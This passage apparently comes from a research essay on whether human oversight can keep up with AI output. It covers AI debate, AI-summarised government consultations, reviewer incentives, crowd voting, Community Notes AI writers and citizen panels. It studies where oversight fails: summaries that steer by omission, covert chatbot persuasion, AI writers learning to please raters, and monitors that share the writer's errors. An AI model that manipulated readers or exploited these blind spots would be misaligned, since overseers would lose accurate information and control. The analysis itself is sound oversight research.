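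So people spend their time on the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. One specification can cover every run of the program, and if an AI rewrites the code each night, the proof checker can test each new proof against the same specification without human help. This lets oversight cover more AI work while people still decide what counts as correct. It works only while they can understand the specification. If an AI wrote one that ran to hundreds of pages, people would again have more AI output than they could easily check.

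### What remains for the person

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. If developers adopted them, most of the human judging would probably happen during training. Irving and colleagues expected people to judge only some debates, while a model trained to predict human verdicts judged most of them. After training, an AI could answer without a debate. In doubly-efficient debate, the two AIs would still examine each answer after training, but no person would take part, and users would trust the answer if the critic didn't object. If users knew about this, they would be delegating openly, and it might work well. But the people who judged the training debates would not have judged the decision the user faced.

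An organisation could instead bring live disputes to its staff. The team of ten engineers has 2,400 minutes a day for review and 1,440 changes to oversee. If a critic disputed one change in ten and each dispute took five minutes to settle, the team would need 720 minutes. That is well within the time available, and would remain so if each change became ten times longer. But if the number of changes kept tripling every year, the team would need 2,160 minutes a day after one year and 6,480 after two. Debate avoids most of the extra time that longer work would take to review, but the total time still grows with the number of disputes. The team could keep up only if disputes became rarer or people settled just a sample of them.

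Many decisions also depend on more than whether a single step is right. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller can easily check that fact, but it doesn't settle whether warm weather is worth the longer flight. An honest debater might have to admit that the two places are too different to rank. Decisions about hiring or medical priorities involve many such comparisons, and the answer depends on how someone weighs them together.

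Somebody also has to choose what the AIs argue about. The overseer in the account example can rule correctly on entry 700 and never learn that the customer cancelled the service before the first charge, because the dispute was only about the total.

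## What changes when AI summarises the decision?

Decisions about priorities and policy, such as whether a government should cut rural buses to pay for a clinic, depend on how people weigh one thing against another. Nobody can look up the answer as they can look up whether entry 700 is a charge or a refund, so there is no correction rate to measure, and someone who followed bad advice may never find out.

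AI can still do much of the work that comes before such a decision. It can write a briefing, condense thousands of public comments, draft the options paper, or act as a personal adviser. The person then makes a real choice, but knows the situation mainly through the AI's account of it.

Some AI researchers say they are already in this position. Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote on depending on models "even to perceive the world", also warned that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. A colleague at OpenAI who posts as roon wrote that they had no choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read the first copy's output. People had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but both work where AI output is growing fastest.

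### The case for AI advice

Supporters of these tools start from the same worry about keeping up. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that humanity is making decisions about AI with very little foresight and could use AI to do better. It proposes "automated deep briefings" that would give people the facts relevant to a decision, "reflection scaffolding" that would question them as a coach might, and "guardian angels" that would warn them when they were about to do something they might regret. Other tools would trace a claim back to its origin, flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or compare AI systems for bias and flattery.

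Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a companion piece on strategic awareness, also proposes forecasts that anyone could request as easily as a web search, and scenario planning that runs hundreds of simulated futures. It argues that such tools could help people keep pace with faster technological change and avoid gradual disempowerment, which is hard to notice or stop without them.

The chief executive of Elicit, whose AI helps people interpret scientific research, made a similar case in *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a talk from October 2025. The aim is for people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to act in it and disrupt it. Machines can think carefully about every item in an enormous list, which people can't. An early version of Elicit's tool answers a policy question with a table of possible outcomes, and users can click on an entry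 to see the quotation behind it.

If this works, it is a scaling gain, because the progress that increases AI throughput also improves the advice. But Forethought acknowledges that people might trust the tools too much. Forecasting systems could become so good that consulting them is almost mandatory. In scenario planning, an AI "game master" decides how events unfold, so any systematic bias in its decisions would affect all the results. People will have acted on a scenario about 2030 before anyone can check it.

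### Ten thousand replies on one page

Suppose a transport minister proposes to replace some rural bus routes with minibuses that passengers book through an app, and 10,000 people reply to a public consultation. At 80 words each, the replies would take 53 hours to read. An AI summarises them in 400 words, or one word for every 25 replies, and the minister reads the summary in under two minutes.

Of the replies, 5,900 oppose the plan and 4,100 support it, but 2,500 of the opposing replies are copies of one campaign letter. If the AI counts every reply, 59% oppose the plan. If it counts the letter once, 55% support it. Both figures are accurate, but the minister sees only one. The AI has to make several other choices like this.

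| Choice the AI makes | What the minister reads | What the minister can't notice |
|---|---|---|
| How to count identical letters | 55% of replies support the plan | 59% oppose it if every copy counts |
| Which replies to group together | 1,800 replies raise cost | 1,000 of them object to the fare and 800 to the subsidy |
| How common a point must be | Five main themes | 40 people would lose their only way to reach dialysis |
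| What counts as relevant | Views on booking and waiting times | 700 people suggested keeping the buses but running fewer |
| How strongly to word a concern | Some people worry about getting to work | Many of them expect to lose their jobs |

The page contains no false statements about the replies, but the minister could still approve a plan that they would have rejected after an afternoon reading the originals.

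Civil servants have always made these choices, and ministers never read 10,000 replies. An AI may summarise them more faithfully, because it processes every reply, while officials sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation. But a minister can ask officials who have read the replies what surprised them. If nobody has read them, the minister can only ask the AI. Different officials also overlook different things, whereas if one tool summarised all of the about 500 or 600 consultations the UK government runs each year, it could leave out the same kind of point every time.

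### What the government evaluations found

The UK government has built such a tool, called Consult. It proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received more than 2,000 replies. Six officials checked the themes that Consult had assigned to each answer. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the answers and spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. Consult's F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. This score combines the share of the reviewers' themes that Consult found and the share of Consult's themes that the reviewers accepted.

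Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, ran a larger test on a benefits consultation, with 87,738 answers and 125 reviewers (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Reviewers left 73% of the answers unchanged, for an F1 score of 0.816. When two people reviewed the same answers, they agreed exactly on 65%, with an F1 score of 0.710. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

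That comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started from its answers. Suppose two reviewers each leave 73% of the answers unchanged, independently of each other, and never make the same change to the rest. They will agree on only about 53%, so Consult's answers will match each reviewer's more often than the reviewers' answers match each other, even if many of Consult's answers are poor.

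The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score for a similar tool of 0.75 when people had sorted the replies without seeing the AI's work, and 0.93 when they edited the AI's work. The datasets differed, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but the department names it as a risk. Where people had sorted the same replies separately, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. AI therefore seems good at sorting replies into themes that someone has already chosen.

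Choosing the themes is harder. In the department's blind test, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human researchers had identified, and half of its own themes matched none of theirs. The evaluation doesn't show whether each extra theme was a point the researchers missed, a trivial point or an invention. In Scotland, reviewers marked 793 answers as containing a point outside the agreed themes, while Consult marked only 47. Reviewers later decided that most of these points had been on an earlier, longer list of themes, so the problem was partly how the list was shortened, but the minister would still not see those points.

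The reported rankings also don't show whether Consult handles rare points well. The benefits evaluation found that people's corrections to the tool's work moved themes by half a place on average, but it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. In the bus example, that would exclude any theme that fewer than 500 people mentioned. The Department for Transport points out that people choose whether to reply to a consultation, so a common theme isn't necessarily more important for policy than a rare one.

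Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. The department found no systematic difference in accuracy between the groups it examined, and the benefits evaluation found none by disability. But the department cites research by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) in which language models' errors when coding interviews were related to who was speaking, though not in a consistent pattern. Random errors partly cancel out when thousands of replies are totalled, but errors concentrated in one group's replies would distort what the minister learned about that group.

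### Time saved and judgment moved

For a review of the water industry in England and Wales, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The checking time averages less than two seconds per response. At the 23 seconds per response that Scottish officials took, the experts could have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7%.

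The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison exaggerates Consult's advantage because it had two chances to match. F1 scores are a fairer measure. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

Staff also read the submissions from stakeholders by hand. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* is 81 pages long, with separate headings for regulators, water companies and environmental groups. It can preserve far more disagreement than a single page, but it takes hours to read.

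The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation, and more on larger ones. Officials have to approve one list of themes whether 5,000 or 500,000 people reply, so the human work grows much more slowly than the number of replies.

Whether people still make the judgment depends mostly on how they treat the AI's list of themes. Scottish officials split a theme about legally protected groups into one theme for each group, because they knew which decisions lay ahead. They found this stage exhausting. Makinson and colleagues report that the officials later thought they should have trusted the AI's themes more, and advised other departments to change them less. That could be sensible advice for a good tool, but if every department changed the themes a little less each year, the AI would end up choosing them without anyone having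 decided that it should.

The sorting itself is closer to open delegation. In May 2025, the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that officials would stop reviewing every response to some major consultations, though they would still review the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes a cautious start, with tests on a small number of live consultations and a wider rollout planned for 2027.

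### Could a summary steer its reader?

An AI that chooses what a minister reads could also push the minister towards a conclusion, by design or through an unnoticed bias. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on covert influence. The researchers gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

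The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but much less so about summaries. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, whereas a minister who asks for a page about the bus consultation will read about that subject. Still, rarity wasn't the only reason for the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving at least one covert argument moved people by 0.068 standard deviations, under a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were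 also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A side experiment in the same study resembled a slanted briefing more closely. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations.

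A minister might resist persuasion better than these participants, having other advisers and firmer opinions. However, the experiment tested arguments, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it. Participants did rate the covert chatbot as slightly more biased. But a page that omits the 40 dialysis patients gives a reader no reason for suspicion, and an auditor would need the original replies to find the omission.

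A personal adviser is probably riskier than a single page. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, with replies averaging 294 words compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

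A page limit might therefore remove much of AI's advantage over a skilled human writer. The page could still do harm, because those coached debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points. An AI adviser that the minister can question all day has no such limit, and the minister would ask it about exactly the subjects they were undecided on.

Summaries may also leave people feeling better informed than they are. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who relied on AI to write essays remembered less of them, and another in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well. Neither experiment was about reading a briefing, but a clear summary gives its reader little reason to suspect that the replies it summarises were confused or angry, or disagreed about what the question was.

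### Predicting what a person would decide

An AI could go beyond summarising and predict what the minister would decide. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, AI systems that take the action they predict their overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Christiano relied on a similar idea in the argument with Wei Dai about whether careful owners could keep pace with careless ones. Models of individual voters would apply the idea to politics by using a person's past answers to predict how they would vote on questions they have never read about.

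The number of such predictions isn't limited by a person's time to think. A minister might think hard about three questions a week, while a model could predict the minister's conclusions on 10,000 a day. But these would be forecasts of the minister's judgment, and for nearly all of the questions, the minister would never have formed a judgment.

People can test a forecast only on questions they think through themselves. If a model matched the minister on 95 of 100 such questions, it would probably be wrong on about 500 of 10,000 similar ones, and nobody would know which. Testing a forecast of what the minister would conclude after a month of study requires the minister to do that study for at least some of the questions. The minister also has to decide before seeing the forecast, because otherwise agreement might only show that the forecast was persuasive.

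There may not be one conclusion to predict. A minister who spent the month with bus passengers could reach a different view from one who spent it with the finance ministry. Whoever builds the model has to decide which kind of reflection it simulates, and that choice could determine the answer.

A minister could reasonably let a model like this decide small, reversible matters, such as which letters to answer first, and occasionally compare its forecasts with their own decisions. Delegating decisions about closing bus routes is harder to justify, because the public could hold the minister responsible for the result even though the minister had never weighed the reasons for it.

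### Ways to check a summary

One remedy is to ask for rival summaries from different AI models. This helps only if the models leave out different things. Suppose each misses a quarter of the important themes, as the Department for Transport's tool did when compared with human researchers. If p is the share each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their omissions, the share that both miss is

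p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If the omissions in two summaries were unrelated, the summaries together would miss about 6% of the themes. If the omissions had a correlation of 0.6, as Shi and colleagues found for Claude's and Gemini's errors on other tasks, they would miss 17.5%. The department's tool already runs a language model several times over the same replies and merges the results, which makes it more accurate. But the runs all use Google's Gemini models, and a minister who reads only the merged list can't see where the runs disagreed. Giving each summariser a side to argue for might expose more, but it would add a second page to read and a dispute to settle.

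Links to the original replies make it much easier to check what the summary says. If the minister reads that people worry about fares, a click could bring up 20 replies explaining why. But links don't reveal points the AI left out, and the AI may also have chosen which examples appear. Consult initially showed Scottish officials three sample replies for each theme, and they asked for more because three weren't enough to judge whether the theme was sound.

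Reading originals at random can reveal omissions. If a share q of replies make a point, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen replies contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A hundred replies would almost certainly include a point that 5% of people made, but would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40 dialysis patients. Officials would have to read about 750 replies for a 95% chance of including one. The Department for Transport requires officials to read some replies at random before they approve the themes. It found that its review stage took between one and five hours per 100 replies, so 750 would take roughly one to five working days. The department's tool also searches for rare but important points, called "golden insights". Officials mostly accepted the ones it found, but that is weak evidence about the ones it missed.

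The minister or their staff could also write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people test their own answer, for example by finding evidence for and against it, rather than recommending one. Koon offers this as a design principle and doesn't test it, and the experiments on making people think before they see AI advice had mixed results. A minister who had written down which objections would change their mind could at least ask the AI about each one.

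However, people may then find only what they expected. Scottish officials liked that Consult's themes came from the replies and not from their own preconceptions. Officials could reduce this problem by reading a hundred random replies and listing the themes they found before opening the AI's list. At the department's pace, that would take between one and five hours, even if a million people had replied. The minister would still read a single page, but could ask someone who had read some of the replies what was missing from it.

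## Can more reviewers and crowds keep up?

An organisation that doesn't have enough human time to review AI work can hire more reviewers or ask a crowd of volunteers to vote. Both raise N, the number of overseers in the equation for review time. But recruitment can't grow several-fold a year for long, and a crowd adds much less than its size suggests when its members make the same mistakes.

### The paid workforce

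AI companies already pay many people to judge what their models produce. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write ideal answers, draw up marking criteria and grade chatbot conversations. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网, reports that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Mercor's valuation reached $10 billion in 2025, which suggests fast growth, but there seems to be no consistent public count of people doing this work across the industry.

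Experts are expensive. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a ten-minute review costs about $67. But pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, platforms were advertising from $24 to $300 an hour to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

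Most of these people aren't overseers, because they grade models in training and can't stop a decision that affects someone. Their marking criteria can be reused on any number of answers, including those they don't have time to grade, but an AI often has to apply the criteria. Even if all 30,000 became full-time overseers, they would be only 3% of the million people needed to review one in every thousand tokens that Google's models process. If their number then grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the capacity to run agents, it would pass the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States in a little over five years.

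For now, recruits are probably easy to find. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The work can be insecure enough to harm their judgment. A former journalist whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined a Mercor project that stopped without warning two days later. The company next offered her work rating chatbot conversations, with 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

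The supply of future experts looks worse, at least in software. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science had fallen by more than 12% that fall, according to National Student Clearinghouse data. Graduate programmes had lost 27% of their students in two years. Those students would have become experienced reviewers in the 2030s.

### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

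Hiring someone to review work doesn't ensure that they read it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that as AI improves and its errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people looking for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) give a more general version of the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

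An AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who pays attention catches a share c of its errors. The reviewer's employer can't observe attention, only whether the final result is correct. A reviewer who approves everything is right 1 − p of the time, and an attentive one is right 1 − p + p × c of the time. So attention raises the chance of a correct result by only p × c. If attention costs the reviewer k in effort, and the employer pays R for each correct result, it is worth the reviewer's while only if

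R ≥ k / (p × c).

Suppose reading a change properly takes an engineer $1 worth of effort and catches half the faults. The table shows the payment needed and how much a typical fault must cost for an employer to gain from paying it.

| Chance the AI is wrong | Payment per correct result | Loss per fault that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $20 | About $400 |
| 1 in 100 | $200 | About $40,000 |
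| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | About $4 million |

Each tenfold improvement in the AI multiplies the payment by ten and the break-even loss by a hundred, because the employer pays more to prevent fewer faults. In the last row, a reviewer who read nothing would still collect the payment 99.9% of the time, so nearly all the money rewards the reviewer for the AI's work. Fines don't solve this in the model, because the employer can't take back more than it has paid.

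Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of results, pay grows without limit as p approaches zero, though a cleverer rule might slow the rise. Such rules include bonuses for a good overall record, spot checks on ordinary work and payments for agreeing with other reviewers.

The model leaves out that real reviewers also care about their reputations and about doing the job well. According to Wharton's summary, however, professional norms may not be enough when the AI rarely fails. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly shows that, in a single decision, a rational person may accept the AI's answer even when their own would more likely be right, because the improvement isn't worth the effort.

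Planting faults is a much cheaper solution. The employer could secretly insert a fault into 5% of the changes and pay a bonus for each one the engineer catches. By paying attention, the engineer would earn the bonus on 2.5% of changes (5% × 50%), so a $40 bonus would cover the $1 of effort. The employer would pay an average of $1 a change, however reliable the AI is. Yin and colleagues suggest creating the faults by altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. The engineer must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, or they could collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted fault is released.

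The scheme makes reviewers more attentive but gives them no extra time, so the share of AI output they review still falls as output grows. Another way to use limited attention, according to Wharton's summary, is to choose AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. The summary also warns that managers may instead delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

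### How much does a crowd know?

Volunteers cost less than lawyers, and a large group can be right even when most of its members are only slightly better than chance. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 in what is now called the jury theorem. If each voter choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

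The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. This matters for oversight because people often catch well under half of an AI's errors. A crowd could be very accurate on average and still approve nearly every mistake that fools most of its members.

A group of reviewers can block more dangerous commands if it needs only one refusal instead of a majority. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, so a majority of them would almost never block one. If one refusal among ten independent reviewers were enough, the group would block about 77% of dangerous commands. But if each reviewer also wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands, the group would block 26% of those, and each command would take ten times as much human time.

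Errors are rarely independent. People read the same news, fall for the same tricks and find the same questions hard. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, n voters carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing how much the average vote varies in the two groups. With ρ = 0.2, 101 voters count as about five, and a majority of five is right about 68% of the time. A million voters would also count as about five, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

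### A crowd that asks the same AI

An AI assistant that everyone uses can create this correlation. Suppose 101 people would each be right 60% of the time on their own, but each copies an AI's answer on a random half of the questions. The AI is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

| Number of voters | Majority right, without AI | Majority right, half the votes copied from the AI |
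|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 76% |
| 11 | 75% | 81% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

Individuals and small groups improve, but the largest group gets much worse because its members' errors are correlated, at about 0.19. Each vote has an 80% chance of being right when the AI is right but only a 30% chance when the AI is wrong, so the largest group's majority almost always repeats the AI's answer. The rate at which it corrects the AI's errors has fallen from 98% to almost nothing. If members copied the AI on just over one question in six, that would be enough to make a large crowd wrong more often than right whenever the AI was wrong.

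Crowd workers began passing work to AI soon after chatbots became popular. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of the workers on one summarising task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model. The sample was small, and the task involved writing, which is easier to hand over than a quick rating.

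Detecting this has become harder. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as if it were a person, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This result is little evidence of how many respondents use such agents, but an organisation that buys 101 ratings online can no longer rely on attention checks to show that 101 people made them.

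Several AI reviewers can catch more problems than one if they differ enough. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewing tools on 146 code changes. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Each tool therefore missed most of what the others reported, though some reports were presumably false alarms, and the comparison can't reveal faults that all four missed. Shi and colleagues found that two leading models' errors were more correlated with each other than a person's errors were with a model's, which is a reason to keep some people among the reviewers.

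### AI writes and people rate

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working example of a crowd checking AI output. Volunteers propose short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The scoring method tries to remove one source of correlated errors, which is politics. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as

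predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a rater is. The last term, f_u × f_n, measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's own helpfulness score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for the other terms. If only people on the left like a note, the method attributes their ratings to the shared viewpoint and leaves i_n low. The method can't correct for mistakes that both sides make, such as believing a convincing but false source.

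Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed letting both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. They warned that AI could overwhelm the raters and that an AI rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. To save raters' time, they suggested reusing approved notes on similar posts and having two AIs debate a note in front of the rater.

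X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. The number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by X engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown but used only 22% of the ratings, so it had almost four times as many notes shown per rating as all other writers combined.

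An independent analysis of the first seven months also found a large saving in human time. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, calculated that people gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X published and 908 for each human one. At Purnell's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, each published AI note still took about 8 hours of human time, compared with about 23 for a human one.

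Raters seem to like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher, yet X published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI usually had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. Both the quality of a note and the attention it got from raters affected whether it appeared.

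CJR, by contrast, found that among notes that had a rating, people judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often. All these comparisons measure approval, and a note can be popular and wrong, so they can't show whether AI writers have learned to be accurate or only to please raters.

### Is rating the new bottleneck?

Rating was a bottleneck before X allowed AI to write notes. Before that change, Fortune (2025) described a study that found more than 90% of notes never reached the public and thousands received no ratings at all. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that 88% of notes were still waiting for more ratings in October 2026, a share that had been fairly stable for three years.

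X has kept the backlog from growing sharply by limiting how many notes AI writers can submit. An AI writer whose notes succeed 10% of the time can submit up to 50 a day, and one that reaches 20% can submit up to 500. Miller and colleagues describe contributors' attention as finite, and their software deletes notes that are doing badly so that people don't waste ratings on them. According to Purnell's monthly counts, AI writers wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 the following February, but the total number of notes rose by only 29%.

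More raters would clear only part of the queue. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of waiting notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication. Purnell reported that just under a third of waiting AI notes simply lacked ratings. The scoring method was holding back the rest of these because their support came mostly from one political side.

Disagreement can block a correction even when the evidence is strong. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and AI wrote notes. None of the notes passed the rating process, and writing them faster does little for posts like this. In October 2026, a study found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about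 the US midterms (eNCA, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

The number of ratings may also fall. Indicator describes research in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched its chatbot, Grok. Grok may not have caused the fall, but people who can ask a chatbot whether a post is true have less reason to rate notes.

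Community Notes leaves more of the judgment to people than most systems do. People request the notes, and no note appears without their approval. But AI increasingly selects the notes they rate. X's AI writer produced about 240,000 drafts in June, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful. If roughly 9% of the notes it submits succeed, as DiResta reports, it submitted about 40,000 and discarded the other 200,000 before any rater saw them. Many of those were alternative versions of the same note, because the software writes several drafts and picks one. However, the models that pick were trained on past ratings, so raters mostly see notes that an AI predicts they will like.

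DiResta also points out that six accounts running X's software wrote 55% of the notes shown in September 2026, although the programme was meant to take such decisions away from the company. The software uses versions of Grok to write notes. A rater who asks Grok whether a note is accurate may therefore be asking the model that wrote it, and if many raters do this, their errors will become more correlated.

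The threefold saving in ratings is so far a one-off gain. If submissions grew 4.6-fold a year, it would offset less than nine months of growth, which is why X needs its quotas.

### Turning work away

People who run open-source software projects face a similar queue without X's resources. Anyone can propose a change, and a volunteer maintainer has to decide whether to accept it. AI has made proposals very easy to produce. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open proposals in February 2026, according to *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026).

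Ronacher, a programmer, compares adding capacity to building a bigger bathtub, which still overflows if the tap runs faster than the drain. The alternative is to reduce the amount of work coming in. Another project, Pi, does this by automatically closing proposals from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes by temporarily refusing all contributions. This lowers T, the amount of work to review, so the maintainers can read what remains as carefully as before.

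Restricting contributions keeps the judgment with people, but Pi will reject some good work from strangers unread, and newcomers may find it harder to earn the trust that would make them reviewers later. Osmani suggests a milder rule of refusing any change that lacks a statement of its purpose and proof that somebody ran it. This makes contributors do some of the checking, though an AI could write the statement too.

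Osmani also has AI sort incoming proposals by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones it rates as safe and reads the dangerous ones closely. This keeps the queue manageable and leaves the final decision to a human, but a dangerous proposal that the AI rates as safe will get only that brief check.

Companies can't as easily turn away work that their own staff and agents produce. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools in this market. As teams adopted AI more heavily, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%. Osmani notes that reviewers fell behind, in well-disciplined teams as much as in others, and that nobody had decided to stop reviewing the changes.

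## Can citizen panels oversee AI for the public?

A citizen panel is a group drawn by lot to represent the public, which studies a question and recommends rules. Reviewers and crowds judge one piece of work at a time, so they need more hours as AI produces more. A single rule from a panel can cover any number of AI decisions, but someone else has to apply it.

Organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents and choose members from those who accept so that the panel matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members read briefing material checked by people with opposing views, question experts, and talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. Then they write recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, a related method from the political scientist James Fishkin, members answer the same survey before and after the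 discussions instead of writing joint recommendations, and organisers compare their answers with those of a control group that didn't take part.

Supporters of citizen panels argue that the public has more reason to accept a rule if ordinary people chose it after studying the question. They don't claim that panels get through much work. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes what Fishkin calls a trilemma between including everyone, giving each person an equal voice, and having people think the matter through. Elections achieve the first two, while panels achieve equal voice and careful thought by leaving nearly everyone out.

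### What 6,400 hours can buy

A hundred people who meet for four 16-hour weekends contribute 6,400 person-hours. At ten minutes per case, they could review 38,400 cases, fewer than the ten engineers' agents produce in 27 days at 1,440 changes a day. If they wrote thirty recommendations instead, they could spend about two hours of meeting time on each.

Real panels work at a similar pace. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the county government should use AI. Forty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or nearly 30 hours for each recommendation approved.

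A citizen panel can't review enough cases to be useful, but it can set rules and priorities. A rule takes the same time to write whether it governs a thousand decisions or a billion, so panels keep up with the volume of AI decisions better than recruiting more overseers does. However, it is harder to be sure that people still make the judgment.

### Writing a model's constitution

The best-documented attempt to train an AI on rules from the public is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Each principle is an instruction, such as to choose the more respectful response.

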